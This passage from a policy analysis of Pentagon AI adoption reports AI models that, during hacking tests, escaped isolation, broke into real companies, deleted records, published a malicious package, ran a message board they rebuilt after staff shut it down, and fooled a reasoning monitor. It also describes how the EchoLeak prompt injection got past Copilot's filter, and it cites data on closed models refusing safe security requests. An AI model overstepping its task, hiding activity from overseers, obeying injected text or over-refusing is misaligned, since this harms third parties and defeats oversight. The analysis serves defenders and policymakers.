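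*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, suggests why such exposures may become more common. It cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational AI than to other people or in questionnaires, and argues that daily use makes sharing feel ordinary. The worry is reasonable, but GenAI.mil partly addresses it, because a clerk who overshares there does so inside a government environment.

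An approved tool protects data only if people use it. At least one official has found GenAI.mil's agents too limited, and the contractor in WIRED's account allegedly wanted an agent that could write code. If the approved tools remain much weaker than the ones people have at home, some staff will probably use their own at work.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos

In April 2026, a handful of outsiders in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen.

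The group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model didn't need a sophisticated attack. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed where the model was, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group was reportedly still using the model when the story came out, though not for cyberattacks.

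eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic didn't name the vendor. The case is best classed as a misuse of access, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The vendor's access controls failed, which let someone with permission for one thing reach another.

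David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if members of an online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for the claim about China, but he made the sound broader point that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and any of them could have shared it.

The case matters to the military because American agencies use this model too. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) continued to use Mythos despite Pentagon warnings about Anthropic. No one has reported that the outsiders reached the NSA's data. But a hostile state with the same kind of access could practise attacks on a model before trying them against an agency that uses it.

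### Models that broke out of tests

In the best-documented cases, nobody told the model to attack the real victim. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on July 21. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they took the test answers from a live database. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, but only after the models had reached Hugging Face, which began to contain the intrusion before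 the two teams made contact. Both companies confirm the compromise, so the evidence is strong.

An outside expert told Scientific American that he was struck by how the agent combined several flaws and kept going into a live system, though he said it hadn't invented a wholly new way of hacking. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's engineers later said models had set up an internal message board before the break-in, traded hacking methods on it, and brought it back after staff shut it down.

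The message board may matter more to an ordinary office than the hacking. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that personal agents connected by email and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. On an air base where dozens of agents read from and write to a shared drive, a hostile instruction that one agent saved there could reach all the others.

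OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases among about 141,000 test runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

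- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
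- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

These are confirmed compromises, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate them. The models mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

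In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and partly to biased reasoning about the evidence.

The revision came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting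 was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was involved. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Commanders reviewing an agent's work should therefore check the commands it ran rather than rely on its explanation.

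Other developers have disclosed less. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after what Reuters described as a configuration error (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular also ran that test, and Willison notes its involvement in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

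Many of the incidents happened in one contractor's test environments, so counting the companies involved overstates how independent the incidents were. Those environments don't explain every case, however. In Hugging Face's case, the models had to break out of their test environment. In another, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorized actions. Better isolation wouldn't have addressed that misuse, since the testers wanted the model online.

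### What the escapes mean for government networks

Several people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW in August expected a similar accident on a federal network. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thought it might begin during authorized security testing, with an AI agent straying into a neighbouring system. Another former federal chief information officer compared the agent to a hunting dog and advised checking that "the back gate is closed."

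Most of the others work for security companies, which benefit when agencies are worried. One put the odds of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten but gave no method or time limit, so the estimate is little more than a strong opinion. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, called the Hugging Face case an inflection point. He sits on OpenAI's board but has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the company's accident.

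The interviewees' reasoning is more persuasive than their forecasts. An agent can wander through federal networks because they are large and old, often lack proper separation between systems, and may share contractor staff with commercial networks. Several interviewees also thought that existing security practices still apply, because the Hugging Face agent used familiar steps such as stealing credentials and moving between connected machines. An agent mainly does these things faster and doesn't get tired.

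The risk depends heavily on the agent's task. The models in these tests had orders to attack something, and most ran without the safeguards in the commercial products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Unlike an agent that drafts supply reports, a military red team's agent would work under conditions very close to those in the tests. Carroll's proposal to have automated red teams continuously attack every program would put many such agents on military networks, so the Pentagon would have to prove that the agents stay within their boundaries before turning them on.

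Replacing Claude doesn't avoid the problem. Google and OpenAI supply two of the three models on GenAI.mil, and models from both have broken into real companies.

### EchoLeak

None of the cases so far involved a confirmed attack through hostile text. The best-known example of how such an attack could work in office software is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot searches a worker's emails, files and chats to answer questions.

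The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The worker doesn't have to open it. When the worker later asks Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions make Copilot put private details from those documents into the web address of an image. The worker's software then tries to load the image, and this request carries the details to the attacker.

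Microsoft's defences included a filter for injected instructions and a rule against outside links. The researchers got past the filter by wording the email as though it addressed a person, and they found ways around the restrictions on links. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. There is strong evidence that EchoLeak worked, but it has no known victims, and Microsoft said that no customer had been affected.

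The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) describes three flaws in Google's Gemini products that let researchers extract users' data by prompt injection. Google patched the flaws after the researchers reported them.

Customers could not protect themselves from EchoLeak by installing updates, because the flaw was in Microsoft's service. Their baseline security still affected how much an attacker could get, as with the medical records on the air base's shared drive.

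### Three causes and their remedies

Suppose the air base's logs show that the supply office's agent opened the ordering database with the password of a clerk on leave. The log entry would look the same whether a supplier's email had told the agent to look for passwords, a colleague had pasted the password into the chat to save time, or the agent's own login had expired and it had found the password in an old spreadsheet and used it to finish the report.

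If the cause was hostile input, the office should limit what the agent can access and stop it from sending data out. Training the clerks would help little, since none of them made a mistake. If a colleague was careless, the office needs an approved way to do the job, a separate login for the agent, and a network that blocks unapproved services. If the agent acted recklessly, filtering out malicious emails wouldn't help, because none was involved. The office should remove passwords left where the agent can find them, block forbidden actions with controls the model can't change, and ask the supplier how often the model oversteps its task.

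The Mythos outsiders don't fit any of the three, because they knowingly went beyond what Anthropic had allowed. That is the traditional insider problem, and the remedy is to restrict access more tightly and revoke it faster.

| Case | Kind of event | Main cause | Evidence | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture contractor's agent | Alleged misuse of access and exposure | Careless person | Anonymous sources; company denies it | Login controls, outbound blocking, monitoring |
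| DeepSeek at the Pentagon | Possible exposure | Careless people | Press report | Website blocking |
| ChatGPT at CISA | Exposure | Careless person | Anonymous officials; agency confirmed limited use | Rules on public tools |
| Mythos outsiders | Misuse of access | Deliberate misuse | One source and documents | Vendor's access control |
| Hugging Face | Confirmed compromise | Reckless model | Both companies confirm | Isolation |
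| Anthropic's four cases | Confirmed compromise | Reckless model, careless setup | Developer's own records | Isolation, monitoring |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | Misuse of access | Reckless model | Testers and developer confirm | Limits on the model's actions |
| Meta and Google tests | Confirmed compromise | Probably the same mix as Anthropic's | Developers confirm, few details | Isolation |
| EchoLeak and the Gemini flaws | Demonstrated flaw | Hostile input | Working demonstrations, since patched | Filters, limits on outgoing data |

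Some cases have two causes. In Anthropic's tests, people left a connection open and the models attacked what they found. Either proper isolation or a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real system would have prevented the damage. Isolation is less reliable on a neglected network, so preventing damage there depends more on the model's behavior, which is the part testers currently find hardest to predict.

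### No confirmed attack on a military system

As of early December 2026, no hostile prompt injection against a military system has been publicly confirmed, in the United States or elsewhere. An Army official looking for secure AI agents to defend the service's networks warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Harper, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*), but didn't mention an attack that had already happened.

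There may have been few attacks. GenAI.mil is only a year old, and most of its agents seem to have limited access. An adversary may get more from stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which are still plentiful.

Successful attacks could also have gone unnoticed. The companies that Claude entered had missed fairly crude break-ins, and a prompt injection is harder to spot because the agent uses a valid login.

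Even a victim that noticed an incident might not disclose it. The Pentagon doesn't discuss its networks. Matt Triner, founder of the IT consulting firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that contractors often face penalties for disclosing incidents, including the loss of government work.

Nobody has measured how likely the public is to learn of a successful attack. If the chance were 5% for each attack, ten independent attacks would all stay secret about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and a hundred would all stay secret less than 1% of the time. On that assumption, the absence of public reports is good evidence against hundreds of attacks but very little evidence about whether there have been five. If the chance were 0.5%, even a hundred attacks would all stay secret about 60% of the time.

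The Pentagon could publish how many suspected injections it investigates each year and what share of its agents keep usable logs, without naming a vulnerable system. This would make its silence about attacks easier to interpret. Having no confirmed attacks would be reassuring if nearly all the agents kept such logs, but nearly meaningless if few did.

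## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

A military that keeps AI off its networks still has to defend them against attackers who use it. An old server may have the same flaws it had five years ago, but AI has made it practical for many more people to look for them.

### Cheap searching

A specialist used to need weeks or months to find an unknown flaw in a program. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers therefore concentrated on a few valuable targets, or on popular software where one flaw could open thousands of machines. Obscure programs were safer because few attackers thought them worth the effort. An AI agent can search thousands of these programs at little extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. Suppose a specialist charges $50,000 to search one program and always finds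 a flaw, while an agent costs $150 per program and succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker using the agent pays about $7,500 per flaw.

Zhuo and colleagues have profit-seeking criminals in mind. Hostile states were already willing to have specialists work on the Pentagon's most important systems, so obscurity never protected those systems much. AI probably makes more difference to the military's thousands of minor programs. A foreign intelligence service might never have assigned a team to the ordering database at one air base, but pointing an AI agent at it would take little effort.

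Attackers have already begun to use AI this way. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that researchers found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions.

Restricting access to the best models delays this only briefly. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026, it estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months (The Decoder, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*). OpenAI soon released a model of similar ability to the public (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026, *CyberDualEval*).

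They also tested ten models on known flaws. The three models that anyone can download rarely refused a request, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky ones, such as writing a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, such as explaining a flaw. These refusals can hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use a model that doesn't refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face found that frontier models wouldn't help with critical parts of its defence, and it switched to downloadable ones.

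### Chains of minor flaws

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton has warned that attackers with AI can chain "seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" into a serious attack, as Lawrence reported in DefenseScoop.

Suppose an old web page on the air base's network displays the names of staff accounts. The ordering database doesn't limit how many passwords a person can try. Its server also runs, with administrator rights, any file saved in a certain folder, but only logged-in clerks can save files there. A reviewer might reasonably rate each of these flaws as minor. An attacker on the network could collect the account names, guess a clerk's password, save a file in the folder and take over the server.

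Finding such combinations used to take a lot of skill and patience. If the base has 200 minor flaws, there are almost eight million possible sequences of three. Nearly all are useless, but an agent can quickly discard the hopeless ones and try the rest. A base that patches only its critical flaws would leave this chain in place, although fixing any one of the three flaws would break it.

Stanton also said that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no patch exists. He didn't say over what period, or whether he was counting flaws researchers had reported or flaws attackers had used. More reports would be partly good news, because the flaws were already in the software and the maintainers can now fix them. But the Pentagon's administrators, who are already behind on patching, would have many more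 patches to install.

### The Mythos test

In 2026 American intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned the test at a hearing on June 11 while arguing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He cited Gen. Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, as his source.

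An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference matters because an attacker can't always use a flaw, as another safeguard may block the way to it. The official's account could therefore be true even if nobody broke in, while Warner's describes many break-ins. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him and may have simplified it. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in the *Economist*, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi thought Mythos must have worked alongside other tools under very particular conditions, but he seems to have inferred this.

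Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, describes a red-team exercise and points out that nobody has claimed a real compromise. Some people on social media wrongly cited the quotation as the NSA's confirmation of a breach.

The public accounts leave out several facts needed to judge the result:

- **Live systems or copies.** A copy may lack the monitoring and the human defenders of a live network, so breaking into one is less impressive.
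- **Source code.** If the agencies gave Mythos the systems' source code, it could search for faulty lines directly. An outside attacker would often have only the finished program.
- **Human help.** The testers may have chosen the targets, supplied passwords or weeded out false alarms.
- **The starting point.** If the testers placed Mythos inside a classified network, the result doesn't show how an attacker would get that far.

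Speed doesn't prove a new ability either. In GAO's 2018 review of weapons, a two-person team got into one system within an hour without any AI. To judge how much Mythos added, one would need to know how long human testers took on the same systems.

The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a frontier model quickly found flaws in some of the government's best-protected systems. That is still serious, because other models can probably do similar work. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had some reason to play down the danger, but many also said they regularly used other models for security audits. Neither Warner nor the official said whether anybody had fixed the flaws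 in the government systems.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a model reports that anyone who sends the ordering database a very long part number can crash its server. Someone first has to confirm the flaw, because models also report flaws that don't exist. The usual way is to write a proof of concept, a small input that triggers the fault. That is enough for repair, while an exploit goes further and uses the fault to do harm. Saebo and colleagues give the example of a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, where a proof of concept crashes PHP and a published exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server.

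Next, someone has to write the patch. If a company still supports the database, the base has to wait for that company's patch. If a contractor built it for the Air Force, the program office may have to find money and change the contract. If nobody supports it, an AI model might write the patch, provided the source code still exists.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automatic patching in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched, without human help, for flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and patched 11. According to DARPA, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Models have improved greatly since then. But the teams had complete source code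 and a way to test each patch automatically, and a military may have neither for a fifteen-year-old database.

Testing takes longer. Staff can rerun the proof of concept to check that it no longer crashes the server, but they also have to check that orders, stock counts and links to other systems still work. Without automated tests, they must do much of this by hand. Full testing can take months for weapons.

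The patch may then wait in the approval queue if it counts as a significant change and the program has no continuous authorization. Finally, administrators have to find every machine that runs the software and schedule downtime. A machine on a deployed vehicle may stay unpatched until the vehicle returns.

No published figures show how long each stage takes across the Pentagon. The following numbers are assumptions for a slow but plausible case.

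| Stage | Days without AI | Days if AI confirms flaws and writes patches |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 5 | 1 |
| Writing the patch | 10 | 1 |
| Testing | 60 | 60 |
| Approval | 90 | 90 |
| Installation | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 195 | 182 |

In this example, AI makes confirming and writing the patch more than seven times faster but shortens the whole process by only 7%. Continuous authorization that cut approval to one day would reduce the total to 93 days. Automated tests for the database would also help, and AI could write many of them.

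Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws, has run into the same problem outside the military. Even well-run software projects evidently couldn't repair flaws as fast as the model found them. When Anthropic announced the project in April 2026, it said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws and that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. They had had little time by then, so the share must have risen since.

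### The race after a patch

Once a patch is public, users have to install it before attackers work out what it fixes. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP.

Saebo and colleagues found that one model produced working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws when they gave it the most advanced proofs of concept, compared with 15 without them.

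Suppose the maintainers of a program that many web servers use release an emergency patch on a Monday, and attackers have a way to exploit the flaw by Friday. A company that updates its servers overnight is protected from that attack by Tuesday.

If a patch for a military server needs months of testing and approval, the server would remain vulnerable long after attackers had a working way to exploit the flaw. Isolation is a defence that doesn't depend on patching quickly. An air base could cut a vulnerable server off from the rest of the network while staff tested the patch, if its commander knew which servers ran the affected program and what would stop working without them.

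### Rewriting old code

Rewriting a program in a safer language can remove a whole class of flaws, while patching removes them one at a time. Many old programs are in C, a language that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. The overlong part number in the example could crash the database this way. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it patched each year were memory errors. Rust, a newer language, automatically prevents most memory errors. In 2024 DARPA started a project called TRACTOR to automate translating C into Rust.

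Translation doesn't correct bad access rules. If the old database lets every clerk read everything, a faithful Rust version will too. Translation can also introduce new faults, because old programs often have odd behaviour that other systems depend on. For instance, the ordering database might round quantities up to a full box, and a warehouse system might rely on that. If no one had written a test for the rounding, a model could remove it and the new version would still pass every test.

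The safest method is probably to run both versions side by side on the same real orders for several months and investigate every difference. This is slow, but it leaves the base no worse off in the meantime. The new version would also need the review and security testing that the Pentagon requires for AI-written code. Rewriting is therefore more useful for reducing flaws over the next five years than for fixing one that has just been announced.

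The Army can start more easily with new software. The early Next Generation Command and Control prototype ran unassessed applications, but every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, an Army official said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Security teams keep scanning the software while it is in use.

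### The Army's defensive agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for its own work. The task force's roughly ten people created and trained agents in about 45 days. By August, the command had 17 teams of agents searching the military network every day, and agents had also played the attacker in red-team exercises, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

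Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said it had deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether a military can safely use frontier AI, but they suggest that some defensive work doesn't need it.

The agents first work in a sandbox. People check their work, retrain them after mistakes and then let them onto the Army's part of the network. According to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, Eubank said in October that the command loosens restrictions as the agents learn and that none "have strayed to this point". In August he had said that humans still made every decision about accepting risk.

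This gradual approach is sensible, but the Army hasn't published how many intrusions or flaws the agents found, how many they missed, or how often they raised false alarms. The claim that none strayed also depends on how well people monitor them. Anthropic, for example, missed one of its four break-ins when it first searched its records.

### Project Griffin

The Army's Project Griffin would let AI agents act on what they find. They would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond through security tools already on its machines, such as Microsoft Defender. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists firewall changes and vulnerability patching among the tasks the Army wants to automate. Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that more than 100 companies or groups of companies applied,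 and that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology.

The Army asked for a complete record of the system's actions and adjustable "confidence thresholds", which set how certain the system must be before it acts. According to Lawrence, the Army also wanted a "master kill switch" to stop pending actions within seconds and an "undo" function.

These controls work better for some actions than others. An administrator can undo a firewall change in seconds, but removing a patch may not restore data the patch has damaged. A kill switch can't reverse an action that has finished. The Army could reasonably let an agent isolate one office computer on moderate evidence but require much more certainty, and a recent backup, before the agent patches the ordering database.

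Griffin could shorten the time between approval and installation, a step the DARPA systems did not help with. It would be least useful on machines too old for the tools the agents use. The Army seems aware of this. In an exercise, it asked technology companies to deal with vulnerabilities created by legacy systems and uneven modernization, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Eubank acknowledged another gap in April, telling reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend its own AI (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)).

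### The joint task force

In May 2026 Rudd created a task force from Cyber Command and the NSA to study how to run commercial frontier models safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of its technical expertise. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that the immediate reason for creating it was models' growing ability to find software flaws. Gizmodo compared the task force's aims to those of Project Glasswing, though its brief also covers the study of AI in all the Pentagon's missions. The task force has published no results.

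Its two parent organizations attack foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so they may want to keep some flaws secret for their own use. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. AI weakens the case for secrecy because an adversary with a similar model is more likely to find the same flaw, and the Pentagon may run the affected software too.

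Relying on one supplier for this work would be risky. In June the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling the models for all customers. Cyber Command is building its systems so that it can swap one model for another, regardless of supplier, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

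### Who gains when patching is slow

Defenders have advantages in finding and fixing flaws. They have the source code for much of their own software, can scan it before release and can fix a flaw permanently. An attacker needs only one working chain of flaws, but the defender can break that chain by fixing any flaw in it. If both sides had equally good models and defenders could patch immediately, AI would probably favour the defender.

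Slow patching can reverse this. Suppose that without AI, a defender would find a flaw on day 600 and take 180 days to repair it. The repair would be finished on day 780, 20 days before an attacker would find the flaw. The table shows what happens if AI makes both sides ten times faster at searching.

| Situation | Defender finds flaw | Repair finished | Attacker finds flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
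| Without AI | Day 600 | Day 780 | Day 800 | Safe by 20 days |
| Faster searching, same repair | Day 60 | Day 240 | Day 80 | Exposed for 160 days |
| Faster searching, 15-day repair | Day 60 | Day 75 | Day 80 | Safe by 5 days |

The defender finds the flaw first in every row. With faster searching, its lead over the attacker shrinks from 200 days to 20, so the attacker finds the flaw before a 180-day repair is finished. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever searching speeds up for both sides and repair takes longer than the defender's remaining lead.

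Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should develop AI that attacks as well as AI that looks for flaws, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones an attacker would use. They would confine the attacking agents to closed test ranges and pass the findings to agents that can only defend. AI agents have escaped from test environments since the paper was written in February, which makes this confinement harder to rely on.

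Their argument about priorities is especially relevant to a military that patches slowly. If the air base can install ten patches a month, a list of 200 more flaws won't help it much. An agent that identified the ten patches that would break the most chains could make the base considerably safer with the same staff. Some of the remaining flaws would be in software that nobody can patch, and the base would have to isolate those machines or switch them off.

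## Arguments for adopting now, repairing first, or adopting in stages

A critic who wants the Pentagon to keep AI agents off its networks for now could argue from five premises:

1. Baseline security on military networks is weak.
2. Approving an AI system neither reveals this weakness nor repairs it.
3. Attackers can turn an agent against its owner through the text it reads.
4. The available limits on agents work well only where baseline security is good.
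5. The risk that agents add is greater than the cost of waiting.

If all five are true, the Pentagon should wait. But there is a serious objection to each.

Some of the evidence that the Pentagon's software security is weak is old or concerns weapons, and DOT&E's latest ratings were better than its earlier ones. But Stanton still described the networks as neglected in September 2026, and an attacker needs only one neglected machine. Security is weak across the Pentagon as a whole, but we can infer little from that about any particular office.

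Approval can also force repairs. The official in Carroll's drone swarm example refused to sign until the program met several hundred controls. But an official can demand repairs only to the system up for approval. Nobody had to inspect the air base's shared drive before ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil. An official who refuses to sign may get less support than before, because in the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth listed ATOs among the "blockers" to eliminate.

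Hostile text is still a danger to military AI, though a smaller one than it was a year ago. The best models now rarely follow instructions hidden in such text, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind on a military system. But Claude Fable 5.1 did much worse against a stronger attacker, and a hostile state has plenty of time to practise.

The weakest of the five premises is that limits on an agent depend on good baseline security. An office can withhold tools from an agent or run it in a sandbox even if half the servers nearby lack patches. The critic can reply that the most useful agents have wide access, and that limiting them requires separate identities, labelled files and working logs, which neglected networks often lack. That is largely true, so the premise mostly holds for agents with wide access but fails for those with narrow access.

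Hegseth's strategy also makes wide access more likely. It lets the AI office direct the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who denies the office's request has seven days to justify the denial. This makes access easier to grant than to refuse. Releases must still follow security guidelines, so Inkstick overstates the change a little in describing this as a sharp reduction in internal data controls.

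Waiting also has drawbacks. Attackers will use AI whatever the Pentagon does, and staff without good approved tools may bring their own. Hardly anyone has measured these drawbacks or the risk that adoption adds, but an example with invented figures shows how to compare them. Suppose the supply office's agent would save $25,000 of staff time a year, and the theft of everything on the shared drive would do $5 million of damage. The agent is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of that theft by less than 0.5 percentage points. If the office first restricts the agent to stock levels, so that the worst theft would do $100,000 of damage, the break-even point rises to 25 percentage points. Many military losses have no sensible price, but the example shows that the last premise can be true of one agent and false of another in the same office.

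### The case for speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (roughly, AI that doesn't quite do what people intend). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". He ordered metrics for how fast the main projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but none for how secure the systems are.

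Hegseth's comparison leaves out network security. A perfectly aligned model could still run on an unpatched server with a login that an attacker has stolen, so someone could accept his ranking and still object to connecting agents to badly maintained systems.

In September, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's AI chief, responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to Graham. That phrase describes giving up military AI while rivals keep theirs much better than it describes a six-month delay for one risky kind of agent, because the Pentagon would keep all its other AI.

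Stanley described his working method to an industry audience in March. "They tell us what's wrong with it, we fix it, we deploy," he said, GovConWire reported. This works for faults that users notice, such as a search tool returning the wrong maps. But after a successful prompt injection, the user may get a normal-looking report and not know that anything is wrong.

The most impressive evidence for adopting quickly comes from the war with Iran. In congressional testimony in May, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The value of this depends on whether the targets were correct. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were right. In the latest public test, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly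 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may well have improved since, but no independent test has shown this.

### The case for independent testing first

Most critics of the Pentagon's approach want someone independent to test AI models before the military uses them. They don't usually ask the Pentagon to repair every network first. Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks the Pentagon skipped proper assessment, said in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute that independent assessment "has always been an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems". She added that it guarantees that no part of a system's pipeline is compromised, but no test of a frontier model can guarantee that.

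In March, six Democratic senators took a milder position in letters to AI companies, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026). They called rapid adoption "a legitimate objective" but accused the Pentagon of "clear disregard" for legal oversight and meaningful testing. They also asked the companies what testing and monitoring they ensured for high-impact national security work.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) covers a September letter in which Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons complained that agencies had "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption and 'experimentation' over effective governance". They asked inspectors general to investigate two reported failures: a strike in Minab, Iran, that relied on outdated map data, and an aborted operation based on intelligence that may have contained AI-generated falsehoods. If the reports are right,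 both were failures of accuracy, with no attacker involved. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the strike on an Iranian school to broader problems such as outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a distinct AI error. The letter therefore supports testing reliability more than it supports repairing networks.

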